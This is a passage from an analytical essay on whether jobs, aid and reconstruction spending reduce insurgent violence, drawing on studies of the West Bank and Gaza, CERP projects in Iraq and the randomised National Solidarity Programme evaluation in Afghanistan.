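Political grievances best explain the protesters' demands for an end to the occupation and a state of their own. The number of Israeli settlers in the West Bank had risen from about 5,000 in 1977 to nearly 60,000 in 1987. The World Bank notes that settlements took more land during the 1980s, and that Palestinian farmers got no more water. From 1985 the army also deported more activists and detained more people without trial. Settlement sped up in the same decade that economic growth slowed, so the timing of the revolt does not show which mattered more. The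 political grievances would most likely have produced a revolt eventually, and the weak economy added graduates who had time to take part.

The second intifada is even harder to explain by economic disappointment. It began on 28 September 2000, two months after peace talks at Camp David had failed. By then the Palestinian Authority, set up under the Oslo accords of the 1990s, governed the main towns, but Israel kept overall control. Unemployment in the West Bank was only 7.5 per cent, and 146,000 Palestinians, over a fifth of all those with jobs, worked in Israel or its settlements. Palestinians had high expectations, but these concerned statehood. Davies's theory can cover such expectations too, but then it is no longer about living standards.

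### When Israel cut off the jobs

From the early 1990s Israel increasingly controlled who could enter and closed the crossings after attacks. The World Bank estimated that in 1993 a day of complete closure cost Gaza nearly a third of its daily income and the West Bank about a quarter.

Because closures followed attacks, comparing the two would make closures look like a cause of the violence that prompted them. Miaari and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing places. When the second intifada began, Israel banned nearly all Palestinians from working inside its borders. The ban hurt some villages far more than others, since men usually found work through relatives and neighbours who already had permits. Before the intifada, places with many permit holders had been no more or less involved in the conflict than places with few, judging by earlier deaths and by votes for Yasser Arafat,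 the PLO leader who had signed the Oslo accords. If the places with many permit holders became more violent after the ban, the lost jobs were a likely cause.

The study covered 373 West Bank localities, with 92 per cent of the population outside East Jerusalem. Involvement in the conflict was hard to observe, so Miaari and colleagues used as a proxy the number of residents whom Israelis killed between September 2000 and March 2002, 831 in all. A locality had 0.12 more deaths for every percentage point by which employment in Israel fell among its men aged 20 to 49, or 1.2 more if one man in ten lost his job there. Across all the localities, the lost jobs account for 148 deaths, nearly a fifth of the total. The effect was more than twice as large for the jobs of men under 35 as for those of older men, and losses among the young had a clearer effect on deaths of combatants than of civilians.

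This is good evidence that taking jobs away increases violence, though deaths are an imperfect measure of it. Of the 831 dead, 510 were civilians, some of whom had taken no part in the fighting, and the number of deaths also depends on where the army was active. The ban came after the uprising had started, so it cannot have caused the outbreak. The study also does not show that new jobs would reduce violence as much as lost jobs increase it, and Miaari and colleagues warn that the two effects may differ.

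Restrictions on goods had a similar effect in calmer years. From 2008 Israel limited imports of materials that Palestinians could use for weapons as well as for manufacturing. Amodio, Baccini and Di Maio (2021), in *Security, trade, and political violence*, found that wages fell and political violence became more likely in places whose factories relied on these materials. They attribute 16 per cent of violent events in the West Bank from 2008 to 2012 to this effect. The West Bank findings support the jobs argument more than the research on Iraq does, which found no clear link between unemployment and attacks. Even so, more than four-fifths of the violence in both West Bank studies had other causes.

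### "Economic peace" and the Gaza permits

Benjamin Netanyahu campaigned for Israel's premiership in 2009 on a promise of "economic peace", in which Palestinian prosperity would come first and make a political settlement easier. In office he removed many West Bank checkpoints, and the economy there grew quickly for a few years. Many Palestinians suspected that he meant prosperity to replace statehood. By October 2023 about 130,000 West Bank Palestinians had permits to work in Israel, according to The Intercept (2025).

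Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005, and two years later the Islamist movement Hamas seized control there. Israel then blockaded the territory, with Egypt's help. Israel says that its occupation ended in 2005, while the United Nations says that it continued because Israel still controlled the airspace, the coast and most crossings. Either way, economic benefits now had to restrain a hostile government as well as the population.

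Gazans had again been working in Israel unofficially for several years before Israel began to expand the permit scheme after an eleven-day war with Hamas in May 2021. It approved 20,000 permits in March 2022, and about 18,500 Gazans held one just before the next war, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). *Gazan Workers in Israel* (Etkes and Adnan, 2022) used a telephone survey of 1,000 of these workers. Most had been jobless before. Those who had worked in Gaza had earned 1,040 shekels a month, while the surveyed workers' average wage in Israel was 6,350. They rated their happiness at 6.8 on average, compared with 4.5 for Palestinians in general on the same scale. About a third had paid someone for their permit.

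Israeli officials expected this money to bring calm. Benny Gantz, then defence minister, said quiet depended on "the continuation of the trend of creating economic hope". Kamil Abu Rukun, a former head of the military body that deals with Palestinian civilians, told The Media Line (*In Hopes of Postponing the Next War, Israel Lets Gazans Back in*) that economic measures since 2014 had already delayed a war by several years, though he spoke of postponing the next war rather than preventing it. He thought Hamas feared the population would turn against it if conditions got worse. Hamas welcomed the income, which Rappler puts at about $2 million a day, but a senior official in its labour ministry said Israel's demands would "not influence our political positions".

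In December 2021, the Israeli researchers Haggay Etkes and Esteban Klor calculated in INSS's *Resumed Employment of Gazans in Israel* that 10,000 jobs would reduce unemployment in Gaza only from 47 to about 44 per cent. They also doubted that economic improvement would weaken Hamas. In 2018 and 2019, each percentage-point fall in unemployment had coincided with a rise of half a point in support for the movement. Gazans may have credited the improvement to Hamas as their government, and Hamas could tell them that its rockets had forced Israel to offer the permits.

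The permit rules created another weakness. Israel gave permits only to married men aged 25 or over who passed a security check, and Hamas set the minimum age at 27. The average worker was 44. These rules made sense for keeping attackers out of Israel, but they excluded the young single men who were most likely to fight and whose jobs had mattered most in the West Bank in 2000.

For two years the policy seemed to work. Hamas stayed out when Israel fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. Then, on 7 October 2023, Hamas led thousands of attackers into southern Israel, where they killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The war that followed killed more than 70,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry.

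An Israeli army inquiry concluded that the army had wrongly believed Hamas was more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting (Goldenberg, 2025, *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7*). Later intelligence suggested that Yahya Sinwar, one of the planners of the October 7 attack, had started work on it as early as 2017, well before Israel expanded the permits. Peoples Dispatch (2025), a left-wing outlet, quotes a document that the army says it found in Gaza, whose writer wanted Hamas to keep convincing Israel that it was "working for economic prosperity". If the document is genuine, Hamas used Israel's faith in economic incentives to hide its intentions.

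The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, also blamed the policy of buying calm. Israel had let Qatar send millions of dollars to Gaza's government, and the agency says Hamas diverted the money to its forces, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). Qatar denies that its aid went to Hamas. The agency listed three reasons for the timing of the attack, none of them economic: Jewish nationalist activity at the Al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem, Israel's harsher treatment of Palestinian prisoners, and a belief that protests had weakened Israeli society.

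The attack shows that the permits failed to restrain Hamas's leaders, but it is weak evidence about the workers. Hamas needed only a few thousand fighters preparing in secret, not the consent of 18,500 labourers. The officials had assumed that the workers' interest in calm would put pressure on Hamas, but an armed movement that held no elections could ignore it.

Israel revoked Gazans' work permits on 10 October 2023 and also barred most West Bank workers. According to The Jewish Independent, Israel's security establishment later wanted to readmit screened West Bank workers because it feared mass unemployment would lead to violence, while far-right politicians thought readmitting them too dangerous. The West Bank had no general uprising in the first two years after the ban, even though far more jobs were lost than in 2000. Much heavier Israeli raids may have suppressed an uprising, so its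 absence does not prove that the jobs had been unimportant.

### Rebuilding Gaza area by area

A ceasefire took effect in Gaza in October 2025 under a twenty-point plan from President Donald Trump. It left the territory divided by a "Yellow Line", with Israeli forces on one side and Hamas on the other. The plan provides for reconstruction under an international Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, and allows aid to proceed in areas free of Hamas if Hamas refuses to cooperate. Jared Kushner, one of Trump's envoys, said the same month that no reconstruction money would go to areas under Hamas's control.

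By July 2026 the Board was planning a trial "humanitarian zone" for tens of thousands of civilians at Rafah, in southern Gaza. Palestinian administrators would screen residents and control access, with support from an international force (Naharnet, *Trump's Board of Peace planning pilot 'humanitarian zone' in south Gaza*, 2026). Planners told i24NEWS that such zones would reduce Hamas's hold over civilians, aid and money even if it kept its weapons (*Gaza 'day after' plans advance, with humanitarian zones*, 2026). Human rights lawyer Zaha Hassan, however, sees the Board's blueprints as a route to "voluntary emigration" and the confiscation of land (*The Board of Peace Plan for Gaza*, 2026).

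These plans attach two conditions to aid. A family must pass screening to live in a zone, and Hamas must disarm before aid reaches Gaza as a whole. An ordinary family can influence the first condition but not the second, so withholding cement from families puts little direct pressure on Hamas's fighters. If the zones turn out calm, it will also be hard to tell whether aid was the reason, because the screening would have kept likely fighters out.

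Progress has been slow. In late July the parties agreed on Hamas's disarmament, Israel's withdrawal and a new civilian administration. Mroue (2026) called the agreement a major test for the Board in *A high-stakes test for Trump's Gaza ceasefire board as Hamas disarmament looms*. Days later the Board said Israeli troops would stay at the Yellow Line until Hamas had given up everything, including light weapons and tunnels (Israel National News, *Board of Peace clarifies*, 2026). In September the Board presented 66 projects costing $2.45 billion over six months. It put the full cost of rebuilding at about $35 billion in the medium term and another $71 billion over ten years. By then Israel held about 60 per cent of Gaza, and most people were still living in tents or ruins (Newsday, *Trump's Board of Peace proposes $2.45 billion blueprint to begin Gaza reconstruction*, 2026).

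On 29 November 2026 Israel approved a first deployment of the international force, but with a narrower mandate than the UN Security Council had authorised, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026). Ravid's *Under pressure from U.S., Israel approves Gaza peace force deployment* (2026) reports that Israel has refused the two-week ceasefire that the deployment also requires. As of early December, reconstruction had not begun, and Israel insists that it will not start until Hamas disarms. Netanyahu blames Hamas for the delay, while Nickolay Mladenov, who runs the Board's work in Gaza, blames both sides, according to Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026).

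The deadlock is partly a commitment problem. Each side would later gain by breaking its promises, so the other finds them hard to believe. Once Hamas had handed over its weapons, it could do little if Israel kept its troops in place and blocked cement deliveries. If Israel let rebuilding start first, Hamas could keep its weapons and tax the builders. A larger reconstruction budget would not solve this, because each side would still doubt that the other would keep its word.

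## Iraq, 2003–2011: whether reconstruction spending reduced attacks

The United States began rebuilding Iraq while the violence there was still getting worse, whereas reconstruction in Gaza is on hold until Hamas disarms. American and allied forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 and overthrew Saddam Hussein within weeks. The legal occupation ended in June 2004, when the American-led Coalition Provisional Authority handed power to an Iraqi government, but American troops stayed until December 2011. Attacks on these troops and on Iraqi forces increased until 2007 and then fell steeply. The US military recorded both the attacks and its own spending in detail, so economists can compare them district by district.

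### Money, electricity and jobs

By the end of 2007 the US government had spent at least $29 billion on reconstruction, or about $1,000 for every Iraqi. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly twice what western Germans received per person from GARIOA and the Marshall Plan together. Iraq was nonetheless more violent than occupied Germany, so the amount spent per person does not by itself explain acquiescence.

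Many Iraqis saw little improvement at home. Before the war Baghdad had electricity for 16 to 24 hours a day, partly because Saddam's government kept other regions short. In 2006 it often had less than eight. The Americans had aimed to generate 6,000 megawatts by the summer of 2004 but missed the target by a wide margin. Insurgents blew up power lines, and demand rose as Iraqis bought imported refrigerators and air conditioners. Unemployment was also high, with official estimates of 28 per cent in 2003 and still about 18 per cent in 2006. The occupation authority had put several hundred thousand men with military training out of work when it dissolved the Iraqi army in May 2003.

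General Peter Chiarelli, who took over the army's daily operations in Iraq in 2006, thought these failures were feeding the insurgency. His staff compared maps of attacks with maps of access to electricity and drinking water, and found more attacks where services were worse. But the maps could not show that poor services caused the attacks, since saboteurs cut power supplies and repair crews avoid dangerous places.

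Much of the money never produced services. The occupation authority at first tracked roughly $20 billion of spending on an Excel spreadsheet, and large contracts passed through several layers of subcontractors. In *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, Berman and colleagues therefore concentrated on about $2.9 billion that American officers spent through CERP and similar small programmes. These projects cost about $104,000 on average, compared with $678,000 for the rest, and officers could more easily see what they were paying for.

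Even simple projects could attract violence. In 2006 a battalion in central Baghdad paid a firm to collect rubbish, and gunmen soon attacked its lorries. The battalion commander eventually learned that the owner of a rival rubbish firm had sent the gunmen because he wanted the contract.

### Why spending and attacks went together

Districts that received more money generally had more attacks. Each extra dollar of CERP spending per person in a half-year was associated with about two more attacks per 100,000 people.

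As with much aid, the money probably went where officers expected violence. Violence was easy to predict, since the number of attacks in the previous half-year accounts for 72 per cent of the variation in attacks between districts. Sunni Arabs, a minority who had dominated Saddam's government, lost most from its fall, and on the study's estimates an entirely Sunni district would have about 15 times as many attacks per head as a district with no Sunnis. The characteristics that predicted attacks also predicted CERP spending. Poorer districts, however, received slightly less than others. In the second half of 2007, 17 districts received nothing, most of them in Shia and Kurdish regions, which were generally quieter.

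Spending more in violent districts was a sensible way to use money meant to protect soldiers, but a mayor who kept his district peaceful could see that a more violent neighbouring district was getting the clinics.

### When a community informs

Berman and colleagues start from the fact that American forces could defeat any insurgents they could find. Local people often knew who the insurgents were, so the insurgents' survival depended on those people's silence. The model therefore has three players: rebels, a government (which here includes the foreign army) and a community. It uses these quantities:

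| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *v* | Violence that the rebels attempt against the government |
| *g* | Services that the community enjoys if the government controls the area |
| *m* | The government's military effort, such as patrols and raids |
| *n* | The community's preference for rebel over government control |
| *i* | Information that the community shares, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything) |
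| *c* | The community's ordinary consumption |

The rebels choose *v* while the government chooses *g* and *m*. The community sees these choices and then chooses *i*. Only the community knows *n*; the rebels and the government know just that it is equally likely to lie anywhere from *nL* to *nU*. The government gains control with probability *h*(*m*) × *i*, where *h*(*m*) rises from 0 towards 1 as military effort increases. Without information, this probability is zero at any level of military effort.

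Under government control the community's position is worth *c* + *g* − *n*. Under rebel control it is worth *c* − *v*, because people get caught in the crossfire and the services do not arrive. The community therefore informs if *c* + *g* − *n* is greater than *c* − *v*, which simplifies to

*n* < *g* + *v*.

In this model, income that people would keep whoever won cancels out, so general prosperity has no effect on whether they inform unless they expect to lose it under the rebels. Likewise, services such as roads and power lines affect that choice only if people expect them to stop working under the rebels.

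From the government's point of view, the chance that the community informs is

(*g* + *v* − *nL*) / (*nU* − *nL*).

Suppose *n* lies between 0 and 10, services are worth 2 and violence is 3. The chance is (2 + 3) / 10, or 50 per cent. If the government raises services to 4 and the rebels do not react, the chance rises to 70 per cent.

But the rebels would react, because they want to do damage and every attack gives people another reason to inform. Suppose *h*(*m*) is 0.5, an attack of size *v* does damage worth *v* if the rebels keep control, and preparing it reduces their payoff by 0.1*v*². With services at 2, they do best by choosing a violence level of 3. With services at 4, the best level is about 2.7. Better services reduce violence by about a ninth, and the chance of informing settles at 67 per cent.

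Troops make services more effective in this model because they help the army act on tips. If the rebels hold violence at 3, the extra services increase the chance of government control by 10 percentage points when *h*(*m*) is 0.5, but by 16 points when it is 0.8.

Rebels can also keep people quiet by punishing communities that inform, or by providing services of their own, as the Mahdi Army, a Shia militia, did in Iraq. If the punishment is worth *r* and the rebels' services *s*, the condition becomes *n* < *g* + *v* − (*r* + *s*). With *r* = 2 and *s* = 1, the 70 per cent in the example drops to 40. If the army's operations endanger civilians as much as the rebels do, violence is no longer a reason to inform.

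The government in this model does not care about people's welfare, an assumption that Berman and colleagues think may fit an occupying power particularly well. It provides services to get information. It could also pay informers directly, but a man with unexplained cash is easy to identify, whereas a whole neighbourhood can use a new clinic.

Treating a community as one person who weighs costs and benefits is a big simplification, because a district contains both families with brothers in the insurgency and families whom the insurgents have robbed. This simplification matters less than it might seem, since a single informer may be enough to expose a bomb-maker.

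### What the records showed

To test the model, Berman and colleagues used military reports of 168,730 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces in Iraq's 104 districts from 2004 to 2008. They divided the five years into half-years and compared changes within each district, which removes the effect of fixed features such as difficult terrain. They also controlled for national trends, the different course of the war in Sunni areas, each district's own trend, and changes in attacks during the previous half-year.

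These adjustments reversed the result. The table shows how attacks changed with each extra dollar per head:

| Type of spending | Period | Change in attacks per 100,000 people over a half-year |
|---|---|---|
| All CERP, simple comparison | 2004–2008 | +2.1 |
| All CERP, with adjustments | 2004–2008 | −1.1 |
| All CERP, with adjustments | 2004–2006 | No clear effect |
| All CERP, with adjustments | 2007–2008 | −1.6 |
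| CERP projects up to $50,000 | 2004–2008 | −5.3 |
| CERP projects above $50,000 | 2004–2008 | −0.8 |
| Other reconstruction | 2004–2008 | No reduction |

In 2007 and 2008, preventing one attack took about $63,000 of spending under the Commander's Emergency Response Program (CERP). The average district had 59 attacks per 100,000 people in a half-year. At that rate, preventing all of them would have cost $37 per person, while actual CERP spending averaged under $11 per person over the whole period.

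Officers may have made better choices among small projects because they could approve them locally. Projects above $50,000 needed a written agreement from an Iraqi official and more paperwork for distant commanders. Small projects are also easier to withhold from an uncooperative village. But they made up only about an eighth of CERP spending, so most of the money went to larger, less effective projects.

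The other programmes accounted for about 90 per cent of reconstruction spending and did not reduce attacks. Berman and colleagues leave open whether this was because the aid was unconditional, badly chosen or badly supervised. In *Are Iraqi hearts and minds being bought?*, Blattman was encouraged by an early draft of their results but asked who could say what the other $27 billion had achieved.

Officers may have started more projects in places where they already expected attacks to fall, since builders could work there. The estimates would then exaggerate what the projects achieved. Berman and colleagues think the remaining bias instead understates the effect, because CERP money generally went to violent places. But from 2007, American commanders commonly tried to clear an area of insurgents before building there.

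Wong (2017), in *How development aid explains (or not) the rise and fall*, also followed Iraqi districts over time but used a different statistical method, and concluded that small projects provoked more attacks on Coalition forces than they prevented. The finding that CERP reduced violence therefore depends partly on how researchers separate its effects from those of local politics.

### More troops and better advice

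Berman, Felter and colleagues (2013), in *Modest, Secure and Informed*, added data on where American battalions and civilian advisers were working. Taking troop numbers into account left the estimated effect of CERP unchanged, so the spending was not merely a sign that more soldiers were present. An extra $50 a head went with about 61 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over a half-year. (The text says "about six", but this must be a slip, since the paper's own table gives 1.22 fewer attacks for each dollar, and the text describes the total effect as equal to the average number of attacks.)

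Small projects seemed to reduce attacks more where there were more troops. In districts with no battalion, an extra dollar had no clear effect. Each battalion of about 800 soldiers increased the reduction per extra dollar by about 1.2 attacks per 100,000 people. The model predicts this pattern, but the result depends on how troop strength is measured. When Berman and colleagues measured battalions per head of population instead of per district, they found no clear extra benefit for CERP projects.

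The result for advisers is stronger. Provincial Reconstruction Teams were groups of nine to 15 people who brought development expertise to military units. An extra dollar on small projects was associated with 3.6 fewer attacks per 100,000 people in places without a team and about ten fewer in places with one. Berman and colleagues think the teams consulted residents and designed better projects. However, the estimate relies on the half-year in which each team arrived, so it does not show whether the improvement lasted.

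The Community Action Program, a civilian programme run by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), trained local groups to choose their own small projects. It had no clear effect on attacks, although it should have reduced them if knowing what people wanted was the main condition for success. USAID's Community Stabilization Program, which paid for training, jobs and small works in important cities, did appear to reduce attacks, though the result only just reaches statistical significance by a lenient standard. Its contractors tried to present the projects as the work of Iraqi local government, so any benefit is unlikely to have come from gratitude to the Americans.

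In *Effective aid in conflict zones*, a summary for general readers, Berman, Felter and colleagues (2013) advised donors to aim for modest local improvements and warned that spending large sums in a conflict zone may encourage corruption and violence.

### Unemployment and insurgency

Chiarelli believed that killing or capturing insurgents could never exhaust the supply of angry, unemployed men. This opportunity cost argument implies that attacks should increase with unemployment. In *Do Working Men Rebel?*, Berman and colleagues found the reverse in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines, where attacks on government and allied forces were generally less common when local unemployment was higher.

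One study used surveys from 2004, 2005 and 2007 to compare changes within each of 99 Iraqi districts. In Sadr City, a poor Shia part of Baghdad, unemployment rose and attacks fell between the first two surveys. Between the second and third, unemployment fell and attacks rose. In Baghdad, the link between higher unemployment and fewer attacks was already clear by 2005, so the walls and checkpoints the Americans built in 2007 cannot have created it. Unemployment and attacks moved in opposite directions even though fighting destroys jobs, which should have made them rise together.

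Several things could explain why unemployment would go with fewer attacks. Poor people may sell information for less, so an army can buy more tips with the same budget. Checkpoints and curfews may reduce attacks but also raise unemployment, because they stop lorries and commuters as well as insurgents. Insurgents may also prefer to fight over places where there is something to tax or steal.

Berman and colleagues found that about 92 per cent of insurgent attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces killed no civilians. In crowded districts, the share that did kill civilians was higher when unemployment was higher. Insurgents there may have been under more pressure and switched to bombs that go off automatically, which are safer for the bomber but less discriminating. The pressure could have come from information being cheaper to buy or from tighter security, and the data don't show which.

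Employment in Iraq changed for many reasons, some of which also affected the fighting, so these results don't show that creating jobs causes attacks. Miaari and colleagues' study of Israel's ban on West Bank workers is better evidence of what happens when people lose work. The Iraqi results do suggest that insurgents were not short of recruits. Planting a bomb can be a part-time job, and an organisation that needs a few dozen men in a city can find them even when most men there have jobs.

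A study by Hanson, Iyengar and Monten, which Berman and colleagues cite, may help reconcile the evidence. It found that CERP spending hardly changed the total number of attacks, but that insurgents switched to methods that needed less labour. If so, jobs could have made fighters harder to hire without making the country much safer.

Pay probably also mattered more to some groups than to others. The National Interest's *The Counterinsurgency Debate* reports that fighters linked to al-Qaeda earned well below the market wage, while Shia militias seem to have paid competitive wages. A man who fights for less than he could earn elsewhere is unlikely to stop because other jobs start to pay slightly more.

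### The surge and the Sunni Awakening

CERP started to show results in 2007, when much else was also changing. From January to June the United States sent five more combat brigades, about 20,000 soldiers, in what became known as the surge. Troops also moved out of large bases and into neighbourhoods, and by May they occupied more than 60 small outposts in Baghdad. These changes could have reduced attacks even without CERP projects.

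To test whether the extra troops explained the result, Berman and colleagues left out Baghdad's nine districts, where many of those troops went. The estimated effect of CERP in 2007 and 2008 hardly changed, even when they left out every district that received surge forces. This is good evidence that the additional soldiers do not explain the result. It is weaker evidence against the new tactics as an explanation, because commanders adopted them all over the country. A battalion that walked the streets and talked to residents probably found better projects, but it probably also caught more insurgents.

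The decline in violence in Sunni areas started before the surge. In 2006 tribal leaders in Anbar, a mainly Sunni province in the west, turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, which had murdered sheikhs and competed with them for smuggling revenue. They began telling the Americans where its fighters were. Attacks declined in Anbar after July 2006 and in Sunni provinces as a whole from October. CERP had no detectable effect in those years, so it is unlikely to have started the decline. In the model's terms, al-Qaeda's conduct had lowered *n*.

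The American response makes it harder to interpret what happened next. Commanders hired about 100,000 men, many of them former insurgents, to guard their own neighbourhoods, typically for around $300 a month. CERP paid many of the wages of these men, who became known as the Sons of Iraq. Some of the apparent effect of services after 2006 may therefore have come from paying them. If so, the money bought acquiescence from a particular group of armed men rather than from the population at large.

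*Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* estimates that attacks fell by about 58 per 100,000 people per half-year between 2007 and 2008, while CERP spending also fell, by about $3 per person. This does not prove that the money was wasted, because projects that officers had finished in 2007 could still have been useful in 2008. But CERP seems more likely to have helped some districts improve faster than others than to have caused the national decline in attacks.

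### Fewer attacks without acceptance

The attack records leave out most of the killing of Iraqis by other Iraqis, because American units recorded it only when they were present. The records are also less reliable where fighting was heaviest. According to former staff officers, a battalion that came under fire 40 times in three days might report 30 incidents, while one that came under fire three times would probably report them all. A fall in recorded attacks is good evidence that soldiers were safer, but weaker evidence that Iraqis were.

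It is even weaker evidence of whether Iraqis accepted the Americans. In the model, a community can inform on rebels while strongly preferring rebel rule, as long as the services and the wish to end the violence outweigh that preference. Polls for ABC News, the BBC and other broadcasters suggest that many Iraqis felt something similar. Between August 2007 and March 2008, the share who thought attacks on Coalition forces acceptable fell from 57 to 42 per cent, but nearly three-quarters still opposed the forces' presence, only slightly fewer than before.

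Iraq's government insisted on a withdrawal date, and in November 2008 the two countries agreed that all American troops would leave by the end of 2011. Talks about keeping some troops longer failed, mainly because Iraqi politicians would not give them immunity from Iraqi courts.

The Sons of Iraq had made their deal with the Americans, but the Shia-led government in Baghdad took over paying them during 2008 and 2009. It had promised jobs in the security forces to about a fifth of them and civilian work to the rest. Many waited years for these jobs or never got them, wages arrived late, and the police arrested some of the leaders. By the summer of 2014 the Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, held much of Anbar. The war in Syria and the government's treatment of Sunni politicians and protesters were major causes, but the broken promises had also given Sunni fighters less reason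 to defend the government again.

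## Afghanistan, 2001–2021: a randomised test of development aid

In Iraq, American officers chose where to spend reconstruction money, so it is hard to tell how much of the later fall in attacks was due to the spending. In one large Afghan programme, a random number generator picked the villages that would receive aid first. Researchers could therefore compare these villages with those still waiting, because any differences between the two groups before the aid arrived were due to chance.

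The United States and its allies invaded Afghanistan in October 2001 because the Taliban, who ruled most of the country, were sheltering al-Qaeda. The Taliban lost Kabul within six weeks, and an Afghan interim government took office that December. The Americans therefore never governed Afghanistan directly, as they did Iraq in 2003 and 2004, and for most of the war the country was not occupied in the strict legal sense. But the new government depended on foreign money and soldiers. The NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) had about 130,000 soldiers at its peak in 2011. As the Taliban insurgency grew, the coalition needed Afghans to accept both their own government and the foreigners who kept it in power.

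### Village grants and elected councils

The National Solidarity Programme (NSP) was Afghanistan's largest development programme. An Afghan ministry ran it from 2003, foreign donors and the World Bank paid for it, and aid organisations did most of the work in the villages. Each village first elected a council with equal numbers of men and women by secret ballot. The village then received $200 per household, up to $60,000. The council consulted the villagers and spent the money on projects such as a well, an irrigation canal, a generator or a literacy course. By 2013 the programme had set up 32,000 councils and paid for nearly 65,000 projects (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, *Randomized Impact Evaluation of Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme*, 2013).

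The Afghan government wanted the programme to improve services and connect villages to the state. Foreign officials became interested in using it against the Taliban only later, as the insurgency spread.

Beath and colleagues chose ten districts that the programme had not yet reached, with 50 villages in each. They left out the south, where the war was worst, because interviewers could not work there safely. They matched villages in pairs by features such as size, altitude and distance from a main road, then used a random number generator to choose one from each pair. Villages within a kilometre of each other mostly went into the same group, so that a grant to one would not affect the comparison with its neighbour. The 250 chosen villages joined the programme in late 2007, while the other 250 had to wait until after the study.

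Before the programme began, the chosen villages were no more dangerous and no friendlier to the government than the others, so officials' habit of sending aid to troubled places could not distort the comparison.

Interviewers visited the villages in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and conducted more than 25,000 household interviews. By the second visit, every chosen village had a council and a plan, but only 18 per cent of the projects were complete, rising to 99 per cent by the third. Beath and colleagues measured violence using military records of incidents within 15 kilometres of each village.

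### Better opinions, but little more income

*Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies?* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2025) reports the final results. The programme reduced violence, improved economic outcomes and increased support for the government in the interior, but it increased violence near the Pakistani border. The interior consisted of eight districts and the border area of two, and the interior gains lasted four years, according to *Development programs in war zones* (2025), a summary by the American Economic Association, which published the article.

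An earlier version of the article, by Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2012), in *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development?*, gives the size of the effects up to early 2010. Every row of the table except the last comes from that version, and each compares villages in the programme with villages still waiting for it:

| Outcome | Eight interior districts | Two border districts |
|---|---|---|
| Said their economic situation had improved, 2009 | About 5 points higher | Similar |
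| Household income, 2009 | No clear change | About 9 per cent higher |
| Unemployed heads of household, 2009 | No clear change | 2 points lower |
| Favourable views of government figures, 2009 | 4 to 8 points higher | No gain; lower for the president and police |
| Recorded bomb and mine incidents nearby, to March 2010 | Less likely | No clear change |
| Violence over the whole study (2025 article) | Lower | Higher |

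In 2009, people in the interior had a higher opinion of the government although they were no richer and most of the projects were unfinished. Much of this improvement must have come from expectations of benefits, as may also have happened in Germany when the Marshall Plan was still only a promise. Delivery probably mattered too, since nearly all the effects were stronger in the 113 villages where at least one project was almost complete. But early progress was not randomly assigned, and people in well-run villages might both build faster and like the government more.

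The 2013 evaluation, which covers all ten districts together, found that the finished projects had no conclusive effect on income, consumption or assets. Electricity use had risen by a quarter, more people drank clean water and more girls went to school, but the irrigation and road projects achieved little. Women in the programme's villages still felt better about the economy than women elsewhere, but the difference among men had disappeared.

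The experiment is therefore a good test of small public works but a poor test of prosperity. It also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the elections, because every village that received a grant also elected a council. Some of the goodwill may have come from villagers being asked what to build. If so, an occupier who built the same projects without consulting them would gain less goodwill.

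### Did violence really fall?

The finding about opinions is more secure than the finding about violence. In the 2012 figures, the programme's effect on violence depended on how far from a village incidents were counted. In the first 15 months the effect was largest at eight kilometres, where the programme reduced the chance of any incident by four percentage points. The effect was stronger over the following 15 months. Four points is a sizeable effect in such quiet districts, as only 13 per cent of interior villages had any recorded incident within ten kilometres in the four and a half years before the programme.

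However, the effect was statistically significant at some distances and not at others, and testing many distances makes a chance result more likely. About 3 per cent of villagers said that their village had been attacked in the past year, whether or not it was in the programme. The share of men who thought security had improved was six percentage points higher in the programme's villages, but that may reflect the same general optimism as their views of the economy.

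Beath and colleagues also changed their conclusion about violence over time. An early draft, *Winning Hearts and Minds?* (2011), reported no notable effect on security. The 2012 version found fewer incidents in the calmer districts and no effect in the violent ones, and the 2025 article found an increase near the border. They had good reason to revise it, since the later work had more years of data and covered firefights and other attacks, whereas the 2012 version covered only bombs and mines. Still, the result seems to depend on which kinds of attack they counted.

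Counting bombs can also make cooperation look like violence. In 53 per cent of the incidents in the 2012 data, soldiers had found and cleared a bomb before it exploded, so a villager who tells a patrol where a bomb is buried adds an incident to the records. The comparison between villages is also imperfect because fighters move around. If fewer men from one village join the Taliban, the next village becomes safer too, and the measured effect is too small. If the Taliban instead move their operations to the next village, the measured effect is too large.

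Beath and colleagues infer from the delay before attacks fell that the programme worked mainly by reducing recruitment. If villagers had simply begun to share more information, as in Berman and colleagues' model of Iraq, attacks should have fallen almost at once. But there were no data on who was informing or who was joining the insurgency, so their explanation is only a plausible guess.

### Local insurgents and fighters from outside

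In the interior, most Taliban fighters were local men who ate and slept in the villages and relied on people there to warn them of patrols and keep quiet about their movements. If a new well made some of their neighbours think better of the government, such help became harder to get. In the two border districts, many fighters came from outside and could retreat to safe havens in Pakistan. They did not need the villagers' goodwill, so they lost little by attacking a popular project. They also had a motive to attack, since a successful project would strengthen the government's hold on the village.

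In 2012 Beath and colleagues had instead attributed the difference to the border districts having been far more violent from the start, arguing that people in danger care more about safety than about canals. A government that built a canal but could not protect the village might even look worse, which would account for the lower opinion of the president and the police. By 2025 they had tested and rejected initial violence as the explanation, along with ethnicity and opium production. Ethnicity had seemed a serious possibility because both border districts were mainly Pashtun, as were most of the Taliban, but in the 2012 data the programme's effects in two other mainly Pashtun districts differed little from those elsewhere.

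The account based on outside fighters is reasonably convincing, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the word "randomised" suggests. Grants were assigned randomly to villages within each district, but which districts lay near Pakistan was not random. The claim about outsiders therefore rests on comparing eight districts with two near the border, both in Nangarhar province. Anything else peculiar to that area could explain the difference.

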